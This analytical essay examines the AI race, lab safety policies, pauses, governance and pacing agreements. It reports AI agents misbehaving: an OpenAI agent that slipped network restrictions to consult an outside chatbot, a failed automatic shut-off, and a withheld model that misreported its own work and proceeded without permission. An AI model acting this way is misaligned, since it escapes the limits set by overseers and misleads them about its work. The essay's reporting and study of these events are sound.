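A careful lab might try to make up for joining the race by going slowly. In Gan's model, if one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. If the careful lab instead cuts its capability research to 10% of its computing power, the chance falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three labs did the same.

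In Gan's model, publishing everything would work much better. If every lab shared its capability discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This counts against Anthropic's 2023 policy of generally not publishing such research. Secrecy keeps useful methods from rivals, but it also protects the kind of lead that makes racing worthwhile. However, Gan assumes that labs publish immediately and hold nothing back, and leaves out foreign competitors, who would also benefit. Anthropic could not bring about this slowdown if it were the only lab publishing.

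### How far to trust the numbers

The inputs to Gan's model are scenario assumptions that nobody has measured. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then adjusted the strength of the competition until they would choose to do so. The 7.5% is therefore what competition would have to contribute if labs raced that fast, and it is not evidence that competition is that strong.

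The results change a lot with the starting risk. If racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the 8.3% hurdle falls to 1.7%. A common rule then reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 4%, so coordination still helps, but there is less danger to remove. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no amount of competition in the model produces the assumed speed, because labs would go faster even without a prize. The median estimates of 5% and 10% in the large survey of AI researchers are below that 12% level, though the survey did not ask about a full-speed race.

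The labs in Gan's model also choose one pace and keep to it, so they cannot retaliate or reward restraint as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. The order of the results is more believable than the percentages, because the conclusion that an extra rival makes labs hurry requires fairly weak assumptions, but the finding that a third lab raises the risk by 22 percentage points requires much stronger ones.

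### How much safety a newcomer would have to bring

Even so, the figures can show how much a careful lab would have to achieve. If a careful third lab joins a race between two others, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75%, and cumulative hazard from 0.76 to 1.39. Assuming the labs' speeds stayed the same, the newcomer's safety work would have to cut everyone's cumulative hazard by about 46% to return the risk to its original level.

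The newcomer could not do this just by being safe itself. Each of the three labs produces a third of the danger, so a perfectly safe newcomer would remove only 33%. Its rivals would also have to adopt enough of its methods to cut the danger from their own work by about 18%. Adding a careful lab therefore makes the race safer only if the race to the top works.

If the careful lab replaces a careless one, there are three labs either way, so any reduction in hazard is a gain. Founders can rarely know whether their lab would replace another or add to the total. Suppose there is an even chance that someone else would have built the third lab. Without the newcomer, the average chance of catastrophe would be 64%, and the newcomer would need to cut cumulative hazard by about 26% to break even.

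A fourth lab has less added risk to offset. Its entry raises the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 81%, so it would have to cut cumulative hazard by about 17% to bring the chance back to 75%. The increase is small partly because the labs in the model reach a limit on how much computing power they can spend on capability, so they cannot race much harder. When several labs are already competing, one more may add little harm.

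All these examples hold speeds fixed, which favours the newcomer. When Gan made safety research a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to 63% if the labs had kept the same pace. But they sped up, and it fell only to 66%. If better safety methods lead rivals to hurry, a careful lab has to achieve even more to avoid making the race more dangerous.

### What people do in a simulated race

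Models like these assume that labs calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. The main analysis included 338 people.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. That risk rose with how often the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a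 winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People were no less likely to choose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

The researchers also found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

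Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. The paper's title emphasises this result, but the evidence for it is weaker. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it depended on what the player had done in the previous round.

The researchers found these patterns after their predictions failed, so another experiment should test the patterns before anyone relies on them. The choices were also not random, so a player's own earlier behaviour might explain part of the link with the opponent's last move. If the patterns are real, a lab that consistently behaves safely might encourage its rivals to do the same, but they might take more risks to catch up if it gets ahead.

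The experiment cannot show what happens when another lab enters, because every player had only one opponent. The danger also fell only on the player who caused it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. People playing online for small sums are a poor substitute for executives who must deal with boards and engineers and have billions of dollars at stake.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) did vary the number of players, but the players were AI models. Seven models played the same kind of race in groups of two to five. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and the models did not share a strategy. Some could repeat the rules correctly but could not keep track of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

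### Whether the careful labs sped up the field

The founders' choices provide more realistic evidence, although nobody can know what would have happened without them. The case that they sped up the race is strongest for ChatGPT. After OpenAI launched it in November 2022, Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its safety and ethics reviews. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared this to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was then on OpenAI's board.

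Google's response shows that ChatGPT made a rival release products faster. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT brought superintelligence closer. In 2017, Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on, and Google had the money and computers to develop it further. But a company can own a technology for years without hurrying to use it, and ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot.

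*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay that imagines a history without the people who founded labs to make AI safe, accepts that DeepMind and OpenAI accelerated progress. But it argues that critics who call founding such labs a mistake wrongly assume AI developers would have cared about safety anyway. Without the early labs, powerful AI might have arrived later but been built by companies that had never thought about losing control of it. This is a reasonable warning against counting only the years lost to faster progress, although an imagined history cannot show which world would have been safer.

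Anthropic's effect is harder to judge because the company both held back and pushed forward. When it kept the first Claude off the market in 2022, it gave up the chance to launch before ChatGPT. CSET treated the delay as a costly signal, an action that makes a promise believable because the company gives something up by taking it. But ChatGPT set off the race within months, so the restraint may have shown good faith without delaying the race much. That fits Gan's result that one lab can achieve only part of what a common rule would.

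In April 2026 Anthropic again held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland paper, describes how the company published a 244-page report on the model but gave access only to selected partners, so they could strengthen their defences first. Limiting access probably made an attack less likely in the short term. It did less to slow the race, because a lab can still use an unreleased model in its own research, and Anthropic's rivals now knew that such a model was possible.

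Anthropic has also put pressure on its competitors. In the forum discussion *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, one commenter answers "at least a little", arguing that there are few real frontier labs, so each one matters. Even a company that cared nothing about catastrophe would have reasons to delay a launch, such as fixing bugs and security flaws, but it might cut that work short to launch before a competitor.

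OpenAI's behaviour in December 2025 supports part of this argument. Altman reportedly declared a "code red" as Google and Anthropic caught up, and OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and health products to concentrate on ChatGPT (Hart, 2025, *OpenAI declares ‘code red’ as Google catches up in AI race*). However, Google alone might have caused the alarm, and postponing advertising is not evidence that OpenAI cut safety work.

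Whether Anthropic was an addition to the race or a replacement depends partly on what its founders would otherwise have done. They had helped build GPT-3 and other leading models at OpenAI, and might have stayed. By leaving, they took talent from one strong lab and created another. In Gan's terms that is an addition, though their departure may also have weakened OpenAI for a while.

Investors might have backed another lab if Anthropic had not existed. Other start-ups, such as Inflection AI and Musk's xAI, did enter the race. But by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier, so another newcomer might not have become as strong a competitor. This suggests that Anthropic at least partly added to the competition rather than replacing another lab, so its influence on other labs has to be substantial to justify its place in the race.

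Someone could think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and still want it to continue, because closing it now would not necessarily make the world safer. Its researchers and customers would probably go to its competitors, and the methods it has developed would still exist. In Gan's comparison of three labs with two, each remaining lab has the same resources as before, but a rival that absorbed much of Anthropic might move faster.

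### Which safety practices spread

Frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, are the clearest example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)* counts twelve by December 2025.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says that METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, introduced the concept of these policies in 2023. METR helped Anthropic develop its policy and published a broader proposal the same month. Governments then encouraged others to follow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later, according to the same paper.

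This history only partly supports the case for a careful lab at the frontier. An outside organisation had the idea, and a summit led most of the companies to commit to it. Anthropic went first, which showed that a company could adopt such a policy and keep competing. That may have mattered a great deal, because a government can more easily ask companies to do something that one of them already does. But an established lab might have agreed to go first if Anthropic had not.

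The practice also stopped spreading. METR counted twelve policies in both March and December 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six companies that had made the Seoul commitment still had no policy, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's policy covered AI that runs on its devices. Pressure from a careful lab seems to work best on companies that compete with it for the same staff and customers.

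In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists such testing among the ways competitors can find dangers that one company might miss. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also share safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but they have published few details of how this works. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often a warning from one lab has led another to change a model.

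Embedded evaluators are a newer example. Anthropic promised to admit them, and Amodei notes that within weeks the White House Accord recommended similar steps across the industry. Trump and the big AI companies signed that voluntary agreement in September 2026. The speed is good evidence that a leading lab can set an example, although the summer's attacks had already given everyone a reason to act.

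Nobody has measured how much any of these practices reduces the danger. A count of published policies treats a strict one and a vague one as equal, and a policy does nothing if the lab ignores it. To find out whether a careful newcomer had cut the danger from its rivals' work by 18%, researchers would need to compare how often the rivals' models misbehaved before and after the rivals adopted its methods, and estimate what the rivals would have done anyway.

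Training models on people's judgments would count both for and against the idea that one more careful lab makes the race safer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published the method in 2017, partly to make AI safer. It spread across the industry, and OpenAI also used it to train ChatGPT.

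## Whether the labs have kept their safety promises

A safety policy that rivals copy makes the race safer only if labs still follow it when doing so sets them back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said what they would do as AI became more dangerous. They have kept some of these promises even when it significantly set them back, and have weakened or dropped others, often because of competition.

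### OpenAI's early promises

In 2018, OpenAI pledged that if a careful rival came close to building AGI, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. It has never done so. It came closest in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and reportedly approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic. Amodei declined, and Altman was back within days. But the board acted because it had lost confidence in Altman, not because Anthropic was close to building AGI.

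The pledge is hard to break because OpenAI decides when it applies. Felstead quotes the Charter's definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and people could argue for years about whether a rival is close to building such systems. The pledge also assumes that one project is clearly ahead, so it gives little guidance when two labs are nearly level.

Altman now wants limits that apply to every lab. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI wrote on 30 November 2026 that it would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing control of the future, and it asked other leading labs to adopt the same principle. OpenAI had promised in 2018 to step aside for a rival, but in 2026 it proposed shared rules so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones.

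OpenAI dropped the cap on investors' profits in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Altman had said that a cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

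Whether the nonprofit lost money from the change depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps had allowed investors and staff to receive $500 billion. If OpenAI paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, while a 26% stake would bring it $104 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the old rules but only $1.3 trillion from its stake, ignoring the right to extra shares. The nonprofit therefore loses most if OpenAI is enormously successful, which is the case the caps were meant for.

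OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company. OpenAI had planned to end that control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, and a committee of the foundation's board oversees safety decisions.

The worst-kept promise is OpenAI's pledge of computing power for alignment research. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI smarter than people, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts. The company said it would spread the work across its other research teams. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing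 power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to its 20%.

Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the promised share would have shrunk as the company added computing power. The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so if its total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI also did not publish how it used its computing power, so the public learned of the shortfall only because former employees spoke about it.

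### Safeguards that depend on rivals

All three labs have frontier safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and OpenAI must add safeguards while it is still developing the model. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

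In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may do this only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the danger had changed, announce any adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the revision also moved the risk of AI persuading or manipulating people out of the framework and into the company's ordinary usage rules.

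A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. But every lab can reason this way. If five labs in turn each added a tenth to the existing risk, having decided that this was not a meaningful increase, the total risk would rise by 61%.

Google DeepMind included a similar condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that it might not adopt the measures unless other labs did too. Anthropic's original policy was the strictest of the three because it did not depend on what other labs did.

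### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

The policy affected what Anthropic did. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its third level of safeguards for the first time. But a few days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. It's hard to tell whether Anthropic had learned that the old standard was unrealistic or had run out of time to meet it.

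In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that making commitments alone did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

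In the new policy, Anthropic argued that one developer pausing while others continued with weak protections "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. Gan's model of the race, however, suggests that a lab that almost stops its capability research makes catastrophe less likely even if its rivals carry on. In the model, that lab continues its safety research, while Anthropic expects that a lab that paused would lose its ability to do so. The model cannot show whether Anthropic is right about that.

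Anthropic replaced the commitment with more disclosure. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By April 2026 Anthropic had met a goal to launch ambitious research projects, which required only that it start them. In October it completed a harder goal almost three months early. That goal required an automated system to find ways around Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people in its reward programme, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

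Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and supported the change, denies that the company broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not revise.

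In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls that Anthropic employees repeatedly told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic broke important promises people had relied on, and so made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. He gives the company credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rule, and for encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

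Karnofsky has a stronger case than the critics on the wording of the promise, but a weaker one on trust. A promise that a company can withdraw whenever its rivals do not join in is useful mainly as a statement of intent, and Anthropic benefited when people took it for more than that. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and by 2026 it had learned that they had not made the same promise and that governments were slow to require one.

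### Google DeepMind's late reports

Google DeepMind published the first version of its safety framework in May 2024. Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's comparison of the policies. The main complaint about the company has been over its safety reporting. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit.

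Google explained that the first release was experimental. But millions of people can use an experimental model, and they face the same risks whatever the company calls it. If labs can wait until after a release to publish safety reports, outsiders can't use the reports to object beforehand.

The company has since published a plan for controlling AI agents and started a "double-blind" testing scheme, in which evaluators do not know which lab built a model. But Outlook India notes that Google's leaders kept emphasising acceleration after Amodei called for a slower pace. Hassabis supported that call, so his view may differ from the company's strategy.

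### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI faced the clearest test of its framework on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The framework required OpenAI to have enough safeguards in place before developing such a model further. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that.

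OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks. According to Forlini (2026), this was the first time it had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI also expects its new monitoring to use about 20% as much computing power as the model it monitors.

The pause is good evidence that a written commitment can affect a lab's behaviour when keeping it becomes expensive. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the contrast a reversal of the companies' usual roles. But OpenAI acted only after the Hugging Face attack, and it released Astra within weeks. It also said it was rewriting the framework, which may make it harder to tell whether it keeps to the same standard next time.

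The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to search for information offline got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot for help. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

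This incident also tested the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had set in August for dealing with its most serious alerts. An automatic shut-off failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If the alert was in the most serious category, OpenAI missed its target by two hours within five weeks of announcing it. It has since built a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that blocks the models if the system itself breaks down.

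OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have replaced Astra. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. That makes the cancellation weaker evidence that OpenAI sacrificed anything for safety, since customers don't want an agent that lies about its work. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers loved because its safety staff objected.

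### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic gave up possible revenue when it held back Claude Mythos Preview. It also lost business when the Pentagon banned its technology after the two disagreed about AI safety.

On 30 November, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens already moved. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

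Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. This is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. A short trial could still reveal practical problems, such as how to decide which models are powerful enough to require a wait.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking circulated that weekend. But if investors do not punish a six-week delay, labs have less reason to say that they cannot delay because of competition.

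### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so it now has public shareholders who may want faster growth. Its founders arranged the voting rights to limit pressure from them. The seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company.

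These rules protect Anthropic's managers from impatient shareholders, but the founders are also very large shareholders. Each owned more than 240 million ordinary shares at the end of September. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because people can care about how much they are able to give.

The trust is supposed to provide an independent check. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But thezvi found in the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' control begins to end if the group that holds the special share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days in a row, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.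 Until then, Anthropic's safety promises depend mainly on the seven founders and the employees whose support they would need to overrule the trust.

The six-week delay goes further than the prospectus, which thezvi had taken to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. It is a small step in the direction the company's critics had asked for.

A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

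### What outsiders can check

People outside the labs can usually see what a company publishes and sells, but not what it trains or how it uses its computers.

| What the lab says it did | What outsiders can see | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training in August and September | Its announcements | Which work stopped, and for how long |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over safety | Nobody can buy the model | How much safety mattered compared with quality |
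| Anthropic delayed its next model | When the model eventually appears | When training would otherwise have started |
| Anthropic met its roadmap goals | The goals, their deadlines and its own account of the results | Whether the work was good enough |

Embedded evaluators could fill in much of the last column. With an employee's access, they could check the training schedule to see whether a run had stopped. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had started working with such evaluators. But they would need fuller access than Anthropic or OpenAI has yet given them. They would also need the freedom to publish what they find, which METR's investigators did not fully have at OpenAI.

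The law also helps a little. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. They can still weaken a framework, but they must publicly explain any important change within 30 days. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to show how its practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union.

Safety staff can warn the public when other checks fail, as they did over OpenAI's computing power. But many of those best placed to object have left or changed jobs. OpenAI replaced the head of its Preparedness team in July 2024, and his successor moved to other work the following spring. By August 2026 the company had also lost its head of safety systems and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired its safety advisory group. These departures don't prove that OpenAI ignored the people who left, but they mean that fewer people inside the company remember what it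 promised and why.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known independent scorecard, the AI Safety Index, about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven AI and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They based the grades on public information and the companies' survey answers.

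Anthropic ranked first for safety with a C+, and no company received an A in any area, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the next two places, Meta came fourth, xAI seventh and Mistral last. In the December 2025 edition of the report, Anthropic and OpenAI had each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The panel called the whole industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

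The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). They criticised several companies for gradually abandoning bans on military use, and questioned Anthropic's military work in particular. Even so, Anthropic led in five of the six areas, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026).

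The institute that publishes the Index is not neutral, since it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but outside experts do the grading. Companies also get higher grades for disclosing more. Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, and Mistral said the framework did not suit a company that lets people download and modify its models. A low grade may therefore reflect missing information as well as bad practice. The July edition came out before OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay, so any effect they have on the grades will appear in the next one.

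### Broken promises or better policies

Critics conclude from this record that labs keep safety promises only until doing so requires a sacrifice. The labs reply that they wrote their first policies before anyone knew much about the dangers, and that a good policy should change as people learn. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, made the labs' argument before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. He compared early safety policies to the first version of a product, which a company releases with known faults and keeps improving. He wrote that waiting for rigorous policies could take decades, and that detailed rules based on poor knowledge might do harm.

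Each side can explain part of the record. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack that isolating its agents was not enough and responded with stricter monitoring, which is how Karnofsky's approach is supposed to work. Its handling of the computing power it promised for alignment research fits the critics' account better, since OpenAI never said it had found that the research needed less. So does Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, since its main reason was competition. But critics who think labs never keep promises that go against their interests have to explain why OpenAI paused in August while competing closely with Anthropic.

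The timing and direction of revisions can help distinguish the two explanations. If labs change their policies because they learn more, they should tighten them about as readily as they loosen them, and the changes should follow new evidence. If labs change them to avoid being constrained, they will tend to loosen a rule shortly before it would stop them from doing something. Anthropic's change to its security standard days before a release looks like the second pattern, although a single case could be a coincidence. Researchers could check which pattern is more common by listing every revision at every lab, with its date, its direction and the next model the old rule would have affected.

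The reasons a lab gives for changing its safety framework also matter. Karnofsky suggested judging companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they list important open questions and eventually answer them. Frequent revision by itself proves little, because a lab could weaken its policy every month. A lab would be more convincing if it said in advance what evidence would lead it to relax a rule, and an independent group then confirmed that the evidence existed.

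The most useful evidence would come from a lab that kept a promise to its own disadvantage while a rival moved ahead. Anthropic may soon provide such evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company will decide in January 2027 whether its next model needs a longer delay, and that it plans to publish a policy on the pace of its research by 15 January. If OpenAI or Google releases a much stronger model before then, Anthropic will have to choose between catching up and finishing the safety work it said it needed.

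## Whether the race can be slowed by agreement

A lab that slows down while its rivals carry on falls behind them. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports him as saying that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) points out that during every week a lab waits, competitors can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Every lab might therefore prefer a slower race and still refuse to be the first to slow down.

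To slow the race, an agreement needs a common limit, so that nobody loses ground by obeying it. It also needs a way to check compliance and a penalty larger than the gain from cheating. Better checks can make up for a smaller penalty. Suppose a lab could gain $10 billion by secretly breaking the limit. A $20 billion fine would deter it only if inspectors had at least an even chance of catching it, but with a $100 billion fine, a one-in-ten chance would be enough.

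Even choosing what to limit is difficult. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Negotiators would have to limit something they can count, such as computing power or days of waiting, and hope that it reflects the danger.

### What AI company employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, published *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement asked the US government to back international work on technology and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not commit anyone to slowing down.

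The signatories' comments show that the wording left room for people who wanted the option to slow down but disagreed about whether to do so now. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted the world to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously of a "possible need" for coordination, and wanted labs to start designing it before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought American support was vital for the liberties of the free world, while Edward Hughes of the company Inherent wanted time to understand how AI would change society.

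### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, proposing that frontier labs admit embedded evaluators, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that those countries' governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would examine how a lab trains its models as well as the finished models.

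*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what labs might agree to. For example, if a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass particular alignment checks before continuing. Labs could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei set no figure for any of these. He committed Anthropic only to letting evaluators in, which left it free to train as fast as before.

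*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the proposal. Altman promised to admit evaluators, but their support committed none of them to anything else.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded without endorsing the plan. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers will not buy a dangerous product. That incentive is real, but it protects customers better than it protects bystanders. Hugging Face, for example, had no business with OpenAI that it could withdraw to punish the company.

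### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of controls:

- **Monitoring:** each company tracks its models' abilities and alignment, and makes sure they do not hack into systems unintentionally.
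- **An internal team:** its staff check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator:** an independent organisation assesses the same safeguards.
- **A board committee:** independent directors receive the reports and oversee the controls.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a company can choose an undemanding one. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign.

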